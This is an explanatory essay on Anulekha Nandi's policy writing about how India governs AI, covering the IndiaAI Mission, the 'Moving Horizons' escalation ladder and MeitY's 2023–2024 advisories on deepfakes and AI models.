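# Anulekha Nandi on how India should regulate artificial intelligence

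## Nandi's work and the Indian institutions she writes about

Anulekha Nandi is an Indian technology-policy researcher who writes on how India builds and governs artificial intelligence. She published most of this work between 2024 and early 2026, largely during a fellowship at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. When she wrote her main texts, India had no law specific to AI. Ministries and regulators used general internet law, voluntary principles and public spending, and Indian policy specialists disagreed about whether that was enough. Her writing bears on three parts of that disagreement: whether India should impose binding rules on AI companies or regulate them lightly, what the IT ministry achieved with its notices to companies about AI models, and whether the country needs a single AI law.

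### Career and main texts

Nandi came to AI from development studies. She has a master's degree in media, communication and development from the London School of Economics (LSE) and a diploma in cyber law from Mumbai, and she worked in India on digital rights, misinformation and the use of automated technologies in development. Her LSE profile also lists a consultancy for the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. Her LSE doctorate is in management and deals with how organisations handle complex product innovation and algorithmic systems. The Observer Research Foundation's page *Anulekha Nandi* describes her fellowship in the past tense, though the foundation's staff list still listed her as a Fellow in mid-2026. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), another New Delhi think tank, lists her as a Fellow (Consultant) on its profile page,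 *Dr. Anulekha Nandi*.

Nandi's management training shows in her first long paper on India, *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, which she wrote with Siddharth Yadav and which ORF published in May 2024. Nandi and Yadav (2024) describe AI as an ecosystem in which companies, startups, universities and the state depend on one another for data, computing power, money and skills. A few large American firms control most of the critical resources, and their lead reinforces itself because more data makes for better models, and training them takes more computing power. Indian startups begin well behind. Venture capitalists rarely fund years of data collection, so the startups build on foreign models, whose makers favour languages with a large presence online. Nandi and Yadav recommend "collaborative self-reliance", which means using what the world market offers while building national capacity. They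 treat regulation as one of the conditions for growth, alongside skills and finance, so they consider from the start how rules affect domestic firms.

A month later ORF published *Moving Horizons* (2024), a special report by Samir Saran, ORF's president, with Nandi and Sameer Patil. They argue for regulation that assesses the risks of AI and adjusts as those risks change.

Nandi wrote *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (January 2025) alone. She starts from the glut of ethical guidelines for AI, of which researchers counted 200 in 2023, and asks how anyone can check whether a company follows them. She defines an audit as an investigation of an algorithm against existing regulations and known harms. A company's own staff can carry one out with full access to the system, but nobody outside sees the work. Hired auditors have a poor record so far. One examined recruitment software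 from the American company HireVue, which then put the report under a non-disclosure agreement and quoted it in a way that suggested its products were free of bias. Journalists and academics have exposed real discrimination from outside, but their methods vary too much to standardise easily. Nandi concludes that voluntary audits are not enough unless regulation supports and requires them.

In the same month, Nandi, Chandola and Sarma (2025) published *India's AI Imperative*, an edited volume of essays by ORF researchers on subjects from farming to military AI. Nandi wrote the chapter on computing power alone and the chapter on institutions and regulation with Basu Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty. In September 2025, the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, published her brief *AI Governance in India* (Nandi 2025), which traces Indian policy from 2018 onward. She was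 writing two months before the IT ministry released its non-binding national framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), so she had only the subcommittee report of January 2025 to work from.

Her shorter pieces tend to be about geopolitics. In *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, a brief published in November 2025, Nandi and Balasubramani argue that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek gave states stronger reasons to want their own technology. Two days later, Nandi published a commentary in Marathi on India's AI Impact Summit, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *artificial intelligence* page. In February 2026 she published *Brave New World* with four co-authors.

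Most of her writing on regulation itself is therefore co-authored. The September 2025 brief is her main solo-authored assessment of Indian AI policy.

### The ministry, the think tank and the law on intermediaries

Two government bodies recur throughout these texts. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. It administers the Information Technology Act 2000, India's basic law on electronic commerce and online services. The Act allows the government to make binding rules, and a company that ignores one can lose an important legal protection. NITI Aayog, which replaced the Planning Commission in 2015, is the government's think tank and is chaired by the Prime Minister. It writes strategies and advises ministries but cannot make law, so its papers on responsible AI are not binding.

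That protection belongs to intermediaries, which the Act defines as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides a service with respect to it. The definition covers telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces, cyber cafés and social media platforms. Under section 79, an intermediary is not liable for what its users post if it meets certain conditions. Lawyers call this safe harbour. The intermediary must either only provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing the receiver, or selecting or modifying the content. It must also observe due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it conspired in or induced the unlawful act, or if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and fails to remove it promptly.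 In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a government notification, which spared platforms from judging every private complaint.

The IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021, define due diligence. Before they covered AI, they required an intermediary to publish its terms of use, tell users what kinds of content they may not post, and take down unlawful material within 36 hours of a court order or government notice. A grievance officer had to resolve ordinary complaints within 15 days. For intimate images, and for impersonation by means such as "artificially morphed images", the limit was 24 hours from the complaint. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India had further duties, including appointing a compliance officer who could be personally liable. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails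 to observe the Rules loses safe harbour, and a court can then hold it liable for a user's post under whatever law the post breaks.

The 24-hour rule already covered some deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). More generally, a ministry that wanted to act fast on AI could tell companies what they now had to do to meet their due diligence obligations, without going to Parliament. It is harder to say whether a firm whose model composes the text itself fits a definition written for carriers of other people's records, and MeitY faced this question with its first advisories on AI models.

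### What the IndiaAI Mission funds

MeitY also funds AI, chiefly through the IndiaAI Mission. The Union Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024, although one chapter of *India's AI Imperative* dates it to 2023 and another to July 2024. Nandi and Yadav put the outlay at 100 billion rupees, or about 1.2 billion US dollars. The money goes to computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, training, startups and safety.

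Computing power takes the largest share of the budget, nearly 45 percent according to Nandi's chapter. The scheme works mostly through private suppliers: the government selects data centres and cloud companies by bidding and subsidises up to half the cost of their GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run AI models. The original target was 10,000 GPUs, which Nandi compared with the 600,000 that Meta alone planned to have by 2025. Supply has since exceeded the target. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced more than 18,000 at the end of January 2025, and The Sunday Guardian later reported over 38,000.

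Some experts whom Nandi cites think the state should leave computing infrastructure to private companies, which are better placed to carry the risk. GPUs need constant upgrading, India is far from world standards, and AIRAWAT, the state's AI supercomputer, had recently lost data in a maintenance failure. Nandi supports public investment, with qualifications. She argues that it leaves behind assets and institutional experience, and that it reaches university laboratories that could not otherwise afford to train models. Her example is AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which worked on language models with the startup Sarvam AI and trained them on state supercomputers. She adds that small and specialised models also matter and need far less computing power, so the Mission should not pursue only the most advanced chips. The later growth in supply weakens the objection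 about scale, but it does not settle Nandi's own worry about whether researchers and small firms across the country would get access.

The Mission's other strands cost less. Its data platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets from 20 sectors, according to Gupta's *Bridging the Epistemic Gap*. The government's Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that IndiaAI and a related skills programme were supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. The safety strand funds work on bias mitigation, auditing tools and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. It also includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a central hub with universities and companies as partners.

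### Policy from 2018 to 2023

In Nandi's account, Indian AI policy starts with the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which NITI Aayog released in June 2018. NITI Aayog saw AI largely as a way to fill gaps in public services. It hoped AI would reach places with too few schools and clinics and too little support for farmers, and it also wanted to use AI in cities and transport. According to Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty's summary of the strategy, the state was to be facilitator, promoter and owner at once, and was to draw up frameworks on ethics, privacy, security and intellectual property.

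In February 2018, MeitY set up four committees on AI, covering data and platforms; applications in key sectors; the conditions for growth; and cybersecurity, law and ethics. Members of the fourth wanted comprehensive ethical guidelines, but they also recommended flexible principles that would let industry regulate itself. A task force on AI and the economy reported in March and asked for data policies, tax incentives and technical standards, and a defence task force reported in June. Nandi describes the years that followed as a period in which the government studied what helped or hindered AI in India.

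NITI Aayog followed up in 2021 with two papers on responsible AI. The first set out seven principles, which Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty reproduce in their chapter. An AI system should be safe and reliable, treat people as equals, include everyone without discrimination, and keep personal data private and secure. It should also be transparent and uphold good human values, and someone must be accountable for what it does.

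In the second paper, published that August, NITI Aayog addressed how to put the principles into practice. In both papers, it urged the government to strengthen its regulatory and policy interventions, but neither paper was binding. They belong to a wave of ethical principles, and Nandi examines the gap between such principles and practice in her work on audits.

The last document in the sequence, *IndiaAI 2023*, was far more concrete. MeitY released it in October 2023, with recommendations from seven working groups on matters such as datasets, startups, skills, computing power and chips. Nandi and Yadav describe the proposals in some detail, including a three-tier computing network across five locations, a national datasets platform that would draw on many ministries, a National Data Management Office to govern it, AI teaching from secondary school upward, and financial incentives for chip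 design. Nandi traces the budget and mandate of the IndiaAI Mission directly to this kind of expert work.

Legislation developed separately from AI strategy. In March 2023 MeitY outlined a Digital India Act to replace the 2000 Act, and in August Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. By then, five years of AI strategy had produced a spending programme and a set of principles, but no enforceable duties specific to AI.

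### "Deliberative and reactive"

Nandi describes India's approach as "a mix of deliberative and reactive policies". By "deliberative" she means that experts studied the field over several years, and their findings shaped budgets and then the Mission. She doesn't define "reactive", but the examples just before it in her brief make it fairly clear that she means MeitY responded to incidents using existing law. After deepfakes of female celebrities drew attention to the use of people's images without consent, MeitY used the intermediary regime in December 2023 to press platforms to deal with AI-generated misinformation. After foreign language models gave warped or biased answers about India, the ministry issued revised guidance on notices and labels in March 2024.

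Nandi's description of India's approach to regulation has shifted over time. In May 2024 she and Yadav called it deliberative, because the government was holding back to avoid harming young companies. By January 2025 Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty were writing that policy had gone back and forth between "hands-off" and interventionist, citing Mohanty and Sahu (2024) of the think tank Carnegie India. The September brief includes both views but puts less emphasis on the reactive side toward the end, where Nandi credits India with a "reflective approach to innovation without the rush to regulate". That is a generous reading of early 2024, when, as she and Yadav had reported, MeitY told large companies to seek permission before launching "under-tested" models and then dropped the demand.

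Others see reactive policymaking in the part of India's record that Nandi calls deliberative. An analysis from George Mason University describes India's push for a home-grown large language model as largely a response to DeepSeek, and attributes the risk of the country becoming a "digital colony" to reactive policymaking. The dates support Nandi's view on computing power, since the working groups made their proposals in October 2023 and the Cabinet funded the Mission five months later, well before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. The critics have a better case on language models. Model-building was part of the Mission from the beginning, but the government called for proposals to build Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1.

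## Light-touch policy or binding rules

Supporters of light-touch regulation want India to rely on existing law, official guidance and companies' voluntary commitments, and to add few new duties for AI. Supporters of binding rules want duties that a regulator or court can enforce, with penalties for companies that ignore them.

Amlan Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts for a paper at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, defends a strict version of the light-touch position. Under Mohanty's definition, self-regulation is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and a firm that breaks its commitments faces no civil or criminal penalty. Firms would take part for their reputation and for rewards such as access to public contracts and IndiaAI Mission funding. Mohanty sees this as a complete approach rather than a step towards law. Yet it does not rule out law, since one of the benefits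 Mohanty lists is an assurance to firms that binding rules will come only where the market fails badly.

Nandi's texts point to a middle position, in which regulation starts with voluntary measures and the state keeps the power to go further. *Moving Horizons* sets out this position most fully, but some of its ideas may not have originated with Nandi, because Saran and colleagues based it on a keynote address that Saran gave at Stanford University in April 2024.

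### The premises

Saran, Nandi and Patil argue that regulators must do more than find the best balance between innovation and harm. AI systems keep changing, and some of their faults come from conditions that no single product creates. For example, developers reuse skewed datasets, so the same bias appears in many products, and a rule aimed at one product does not address the source. Other risks appear only when a system is in use. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day because it had begun to post racist messages. Saran and colleagues conclude from this that systems that learn from their users need guardrails.

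This is a good reason for rules that can change, but the trade-off remains. As they acknowledge, testing a model for bias adds to computing and development costs, and a company then has to choose between a safer product and a faster launch.

India also has to build much of the industry it wants to regulate. In *Digital Dreams*, Nandi and Yadav compare India with richer competitors. Indian AI startups raised 3.24 billion US dollars in 2022, against 13.41 billion in China and 47.36 billion in the United States. The AIRAWAT supercomputer had a peak capacity of about 13 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), while China's Tianhe-2A reached 61.4. India has plenty of data, but little of it has the labels developers need, and public bodies store it in incompatible formats. No Indian language was among the ten most common on the internet.

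The record on skills is more mixed. Nandi and Yadav report that AI skills were 3.23 times as common in India as the global average, and that Indian developers contributed 24 percent of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, more than developers in the United States or Europe. But GitHub users gave the Indian projects the fewest "stars", which work like likes on social media. Indian employers were short of an estimated 213,000 AI professionals, and many of the best students left to take doctorates abroad. About 80 percent of the country's generative AI startups did not yet have a market-ready product.

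These figures show that Indian firms lacked money, machines and usable data at a time when India had no AI law that could have caused the shortages. They do not measure the effect of regulation, so they make a strong case for public investment and a much weaker one for light rules. Nandi and Yadav expect some rules to help. They recommend standards for managing trust, risk and security in AI systems because they think clear standards make compliance easier and customers more willing to buy. In support, they offer a forecast of a possible 50 percent gain in adoption and business results by 2026.

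Liability is the next difficulty. When an AI system harms someone, a court has to decide who was at fault, and Saran, Nandi and Patil consider three ways to do so. Product liability depends on a defect, but a system that keeps learning may develop a fault its maker could not foresee. If the law treats the AI as an agent and the company that deploys it as the principal, the deployer is held responsible, and they think few would accept that. If the law makes the AI itself a legal person, it must also settle whether software can own property or sign contracts. Companies can benefit from this uncertainty. In its terms for generative AI, Google disclaims ownership of what the system produces, which frees users from copyright worries but makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harmful output. Saran and colleagues warn that AI companies could end up with "an invisible safe harbour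 of their own making", beyond the one that Indian law gives to intermediaries.

Unclear liability is an argument for legislation, because a voluntary code cannot establish who must compensate a victim. But it also makes legislation hard to write. Legislators could get around this by imposing duties that do not depend on tracing the cause of a particular harm, such as testing systems and keeping records, and Saran and colleagues do recommend documentation and regular audits.

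Their last premise is that ethical principles without legal force are "toothless", because a company that ignores them suffers no consequence. Some principles also conflict in practice. For example, a developer who collects little personal data to protect privacy may end up with a dataset that leaves whole groups out. Others apply only to a narrow sector. But they do not think legal force is enough either, and on their view a statute would be little better than a code of ethics if it were just as vague. Citing a commentary by Nandi, they criticise the first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, because it does not spell out obligations or say who is liable.

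### The "Moving Horizons" framework

The framework combines two theories. Under risk-based regulation, a rule's strictness depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, while under responsive regulation it depends on how the company behaves. Saran, Nandi and Patil set out four components.

Regulators begin with their own capacity to adapt. They identify the problem, work out whom it is likely to affect, and bring in the right government department. The idea of "dynamic capabilities" comes from the management theorist David Teece, who used it to describe how firms rearrange their skills as markets change.

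They then map the risk by classifying its severity, tracing its causes and effects as far as possible, and dividing responsibility among the parties involved.

Next, governments, businesses, users and academics agree on guidance, standards and benchmarks, so that a company knows how to show it has reduced a risk. They revise these as the technology changes.

The last component is escalation. Depending on the class of risk, regulation can begin with self-regulation. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, followed by the government regulators responsible for the issue. The final step is to shut the system down.

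This ladder comes from responsive regulation, a theory that John Braithwaite, a professor at the Australian National University, developed with Ian Ayres to explain when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005), Braithwaite adapted it to countries with weak regulators. The evidence was that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. The regulator therefore starts with dialogue, which is inexpensive and respectful, and moves to penalties only if dialogue fails. Penalties work on a manager who calculates that breaking the law is profitable, but not on one who lacks the competence to comply. In that case, the last step is to remove the manager or revoke the company's licence.

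Braithwaite insists on a "big stick" at the top, because companies negotiate seriously when they can see what comes next. In the lecture that Saran and colleagues cite, summarised in UBC's *The Essence of Responsive Regulation*, he calls it a paradox that a regulator able to get tough can spend most of its time helping companies improve.

In *Moving Horizons*, Saran and colleagues let the class of risk decide where on the pyramid the regulator starts. In Braithwaite's original, the regulator should normally try dialogue first, even with a nuclear plant that breaks safety law, and skip it only for compelling reasons. Starting according to risk seems wise for AI systems that could do severe damage while talks are still under way. But Saran and colleagues describe only the way up the pyramid, while Braithwaite's regulator comes back down once a company reforms. They also don't mention fines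 or other graded penalties between the regulator's involvement and shutdown.

A more serious omission is civil society's role in enforcement. In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless third parties, above all NGOs, take part in it. Saran and colleagues want a "citizen-centric approach" and would have users help write standards, but the only non-state enforcers they name are industry and professional bodies.

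Alongside the ladder, they propose a three-stage test for new products, modelled on how Covid-19 vaccines were tested. A developer would first try the product in a sandbox (a supervised, controlled setting), then test it on a large population, and only then sell it. The idea comes from an article Saran wrote with two other co-authors in January 2024. It is appealing because governments kept these stages for vaccines even when delay meant more deaths, so commercial urgency is a poor excuse for skipping them.

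The comparison with vaccine trials is weaker than it seems, though. Companies have to complete those trials because they cannot sell a vaccine until a regulator approves it. If India required the same approval for AI, it would have a licensing system, which is far from starting with self-regulation and closer to the permission requirement that MeitY announced and dropped in March 2024. Without an approval requirement, companies could skip the stages. Saran and colleagues do not say which products would need the test or who would judge the results. Developers also update models after release, so a single test before launch would soon be out of date.

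### An invented case: the biased hiring tool

To see how the ladder works, suppose 200 employers use software from a startup in Pune to rank job applications. The startup built it on an American language model and trained it further on ten years of hiring records. The software gives low scores to women who have taken time off to raise children.

Officials would first settle which department is responsible, perhaps the labour ministry with technical help from MeitY. They would then identify the causes of the bias. The old records reflect employers who preferred men, the American model may add its own bias, and some employers have set the software to penalise gaps in a CV. The startup, the American developer and the employers share responsibility. The startup would get guidance on how to compare scores for men and women, and a public test dataset would help it do so cheaply.

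The startup gets the first chance to fix the problem. If it tests the tool, publishes the results and corrects the scores, nothing more happens. If it does nothing, an industry association brings in an outside auditor and threatens to expel the company. If the startup hides its data from the auditor, a government regulator orders it to hand over the data and repair the tool. If it still refuses, the regulator bans the tool.

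In this invented case the ladder works reasonably well on the startup, which is small, Indian and easy to identify. The women the software rejected before the ban still have no compensation, because the ladder governs only the company's future conduct. The ladder also does very little about the American developer.

### "Pro-innovation" and "mandated"

Nandi's solo brief of September 2025 is harder to classify. She writes that India "must align" with the "pro-innovation" approach that G20 leaders endorsed at their New Delhi summit, because AI promises gains in productivity and growth. But she also writes that finding where an AI system failed and who is responsible "would require mandated institutional and compliance mechanisms", adjusted to the size and capacity of each startup or developer.

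The two statements are compatible if "pro-innovation" means rules that firms can afford. A large company might have to commission a full audit while a small one fills in a checklist. But "mandated" rules out a purely voluntary system like Mohanty's, and Nandi does not say what law would impose the mandate. She also says only what a solution would require, which is weaker than calling for it.

Size is an awkward basis for such duties. *Moving Horizons* ties the strictness of regulation to the likelihood and severity of harm, and a small firm can do a lot of harm, as the invented startup does with its 200 clients. If the startup has lighter duties because it is small, the applicants are less safe than they would be with a larger supplier. A regulator could base what a firm must achieve on risk and how much help it gets on size, but Nandi does not work this out.

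Nandi wants "tangible investments" in systems to oversee compliance, but she also wants governance that puts no additional burden on public spending. Companies could pay for their own audits, but someone would still have to check the auditors. She does not mention the escalation ladder in the brief, so it is unclear how far she still relied on it by then.

### Where escalation could fail

A regulatory ladder works only as well as the regulator applying it. Braithwaite admits that poorer countries have fewer and less educated regulatory staff. An inspector may be able to check that a machine has a guard but not to judge a company's own safety plan, and auditing an AI system is much more like judging the plan. He cites research from the early 1990s that put India among the countries with uneven but improving state capacity.

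His remedy is for a weak regulator to bring in professional bodies, NGOs, international organisations or foreign agencies when self-regulation fails, and to add more of them if the company still resists. Saran and colleagues call their version "networked escalation" for this reason, and add that the regulators themselves will need technical as well as legal expertise. However, much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies, so a regulator that relies on industry bodies for it may be letting the industry judge itself.

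Braithwaite also proposes that a whistle-blower who successfully prosecutes a company should receive 25 percent of the penalty, a remedy that *Moving Horizons* does not take up. This might suit AI well, since employees often know about a flaw long before outsiders can detect it, but penalties would have to be large enough to make a share worthwhile.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Saran and colleagues complain that large technology companies negotiate with capitals such as Brussels and ignore the rest, and Braithwaite calls the regulation of multinationals "much more difficult". He suggests enlisting international NGOs, agencies in the company's home country and auditors from its own headquarters. India's one strong threat is to close its very large market. But a ban would also cut off the Indian startups that build on foreign models, so a company may doubt that the government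 would impose one. A ban may also fail to stop people using a model that its developer has already released for anyone to download.

It is also unclear who decides to escalate. In Braithwaite's theory, whoever runs the pyramid, which may be a state agency or an NGO with enough allies, escalates when the company fails to reform. Saran and colleagues refer only to government bodies "aligned to the issue". A hiring tool could concern the labour ministry, MeitY and the data protection authorities at once, and each could wait for the others. The proposal also sets no deadline for deciding that a step has failed and gives the company no right of appeal, so officials could move too slowly against a powerful firm or too quickly against an unpopular one.

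### The government's case and its critics

Until 2026 the Indian government argued that it was too early for an AI statute. Pandey summarises this argument, then criticises it, in *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance* (January 2026). According to the argument, AI is hard to define and changes quickly, so Parliament might pass a "half-baked" law that holds back experiments and soon goes out of date. Officials would learn more by watching how companies use AI, and could amend existing laws when problems appeared.

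Pandey, a law student, replies that soft law needs strong institutions and a habit of compliance, and that India has a record of weak enforcement. If companies deploy AI before regulators verify it, Pandey argues, citizens become the test subjects. Some of the evidence doesn't support the case against voluntary AI rules. For example, Pandey notes that Indian organisations faced more than 2,000 cyberattacks a week on average in 2025, which shows that digital life in India is risky but not that such rules have failed. The stronger argument is that a company under pressure to launch has little reason to pay for safeguards that its competitors can skip.

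The remedies address the objection that a law would be premature. A sunrise clause would delay the law until the government had staffed and funded the bodies that enforce it. A sunset clause would end the law after two or three years unless a review showed that it worked. Penalties would range from warnings to fines to limits on a company's operations, with the triggers set in advance.

In *Moving Horizons*, Saran and colleagues want regulators to revise standards as the technology develops, so they could tell the government that rules need not be rigid. They could tell critics like Pandey that voluntary measures are only the beginning. But a regulator needs legal power to order a company to shut down a product, and they do not say where that power would come from. The graded penalties that Pandey proposes would fill the gap in the upper part of their ladder of measures, and would probably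 need legislation.

The government has since moved towards the critics' position. In July 2026 the IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms must follow, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He pointed out that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, now controlled access to some advanced models. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that the plan would give industry a key role in regulation, which sounds like the lower part of the ladder. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue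 consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

The paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The government had already given the speed of AI development as its reason for not legislating, and was now postponing a discussion of legislation for the same reason. This supports Saran and colleagues' view that regulators need to be able to revise rules after making them, since a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may wait indefinitely.

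A law would also have to cover the state, which the ladder in *Moving Horizons* leaves out. That ladder is for companies, which answer to industry bodies and then to the government. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. If a welfare department used a biased system to decide who receives benefits, no industry association could discipline it, and the officials with the power to shut the system down might be the ones who had bought it.

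## MeitY's advisories on AI models and the labelling rules that followed

In March 2024 MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before releasing certain AI models, and two weeks later it replaced that demand with one for warnings and labels. Both demands came in advisories, which are notices about duties companies already have. MeitY first made labels binding in February 2026, but only for realistic images, video and sound.

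### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes on 17 November 2023. Over the next month Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, held two meetings with platforms, and on 26 December MeitY issued an advisory based on what was agreed there. CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, a reprint of the government's press release, lists the duties. Platforms had to tell users in clear language what the IT Rules prohibit, at registration and at every login and upload. They also had to explain the criminal penalties and warn users that platforms must report violations to the police.

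MeitY banned nothing new, since the Rules already prohibited 11 kinds of content, including misinformation and impersonation. Chandrasekhar said the ministry would watch how companies complied and amend the Rules if necessary.

### Gemini and the advisory of 1 March 2024

In February 2024 a post on X drew attention to an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, about whether Modi was a fascist. The answer described him as "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024). Chandrasekhar called it a direct violation of the rules for intermediaries and of criminal law. MeitY issued its next advisory on 1 March, weeks before a general election.

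In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY said companies needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, and MeitY suggested doing this with a consent pop-up. Their systems were not to permit bias, discrimination or threats to elections. If a tool could produce deepfakes or misinformation, the company should attach a permanent label or identifier so the content could be traced. MeitY wanted immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution.

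The advisory did not settle whether Google is an intermediary for text that its own model generates. MeitY addressed it to "intermediaries or platforms", but Indian law does not define "platform". The clause on unlawful content concerns what users post with the help of AI. Gemini's answer fits more easily under the clauses on bias and unreliable models.

MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so the permission rule, read literally, could apply to all of them. The ministry also didn't say which office would give permission, what evidence it would require or how long approval would take. Startups complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval process.

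On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that the advisory was meant for "significant platforms" and not for startups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said it applied to large social media companies, a category that the IT Rules do define. His reading would have exempted a company with a popular chatbot but no social network. Both ministers also said the advisory was not binding, according to *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a briefing by the law firm JSA.

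In another post that day, Chandrasekhar presented asking for permission as a kind of insurance that could protect a platform from liability if an under-tested model caused harm. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) asked what law allowed the government to offer this protection and why it would exclude startups. Sinha argued that an advisory can explain existing duties but has no statutory force, and MeitY cited no law that let it demand prior approval.

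### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The table draws on comparisons by two Indian law firms, AZB & Partners (*MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024) and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan (2024).

| Duty | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
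| Warning that output may be unreliable | Required, with a consent pop-up suggested | Kept, with a pop-up "or equivalent mechanism" |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Required | Kept |
| No unlawful content from users | Content that breaks the IT Rules or the IT Act | Extended to content that breaks any other law |
| Label or identifier on possible deepfakes and misinformation | Traces content to the tool, its user or the originator | Kept, and must also identify anyone who alters the content |
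| Telling users the consequences of unlawful content | Required | Kept |

MeitY had already threatened users with prosecution on 1 March, although the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) wrote that the second version extended the consequences of non-compliance to users as well as companies.

The new text left out the ministers' exemptions and again applied to all intermediaries and platforms. But MeitY reportedly sent it to only eight, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. The list did not include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

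AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding, because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act. Companies still had reason to be careful. CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, noted in an April 2024 essay that MeitY called the advisory non-binding while asking for immediate compliance and warning of prosecution. CeRAI welcomed the notices to users as easy to implement and likely to slow the spread of deepfakes. But it thought the duty to avoid bias was nearly impossible to meet without benchmarks, and it doubted that companies could always trace the person who had altered a file, especially outside their own platform.

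### Nandi's reading

In her September 2025 brief, Nandi traces the advisories to celebrity deepfakes and to foreign models whose outputs did not fit Indian realities. She describes only the version of 15 March, which makes the episode look milder than it does in the source she links to. That source, JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), explains that MeitY had just dropped a demand for prior approval.

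Nandi's explanation of the March guidance works better for a model that gets caste wrong or performs badly in Tamil, and so does not fit Indian realities, than for one that reports what critics say about the Prime Minister. Such an answer is political speech, and his own government is a poor judge of whether it is biased. Nandi does not mention Gemini, so she may have had other cases in mind.

In their January 2025 chapter, Nandi and colleagues say MeitY issued the advisory and "subsequently revised" it. They write that it "mandates" duties, although both ministers had called it voluntary. They then ask for a "stable, predictable policy environment", which could be a criticism of the events of March 2024, but they do not make the connection. Nandi's texts do not judge the permission rule.

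### Testing the advisories against the escalation ladder

The ladder from self-regulation to shutdown in Saran and colleagues' *Moving Horizons* is useful for comparing the two versions, though the paper does not discuss the advisories.

On 1 March MeitY started near the top of the ladder by demanding government approval before companies had failed to regulate themselves or any industry body had stepped in. The ladder allows regulators to start high when risks are severe, but MeitY did not classify risks. A model is unreliable if it often makes mistakes, however little harm they do, so an unreliable chatbot that recommends films would need permission just as much as one that gives medical advice. Companies also had no standards or benchmarks showing how to qualify for approval.

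The 15 March version starts with the lowest level of intervention, self-regulation, in which companies warn users and label content themselves. That is closer to what Saran, Nandi and Patil recommend, but MeitY named nobody to step in if companies did nothing. It also dropped the status report, its simplest way of finding out whether self-regulation had failed and it needed to escalate.

Prior permission also differs from the staged testing that Saran, Nandi and Patil favour, even if India made the stages compulsory and so required official approval. Each stage produces evidence for the next decision, whereas MeitY asked companies to get permission without naming any test on which it would be based. The permission rule would even have obstructed the large trial that follows the sandbox, because that trial puts a model still under test in front of the public. Saran and colleagues also want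 testing to show how an imported foundation model affects local people once developers have built their own software on it, which officials would not learn by approving only the original model.

### Agility or poor drafting?

Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, saw the reversal as a good sign. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) argued that the government had shown "nimbleness and agility" by hearing the objections, returning responsibility to the companies and keeping the option of acting against deepfakes. He expected the change to encourage large developers to bring their models to India. His evidence of investors' confidence includes partnerships that the chip company Nvidia announced with Reliance and Tata, but those date from September 2023, so they don't show how companies reacted to the reversal.

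Writing on 6 March, Sinha compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy that the government had withdrawn within a month in 2015, blaming a junior officer for the drafting. This time, he thought, the government was "bullish rather than contrite". MeitY backed down nine days later, so Nachiappan's argument is stronger on that point.

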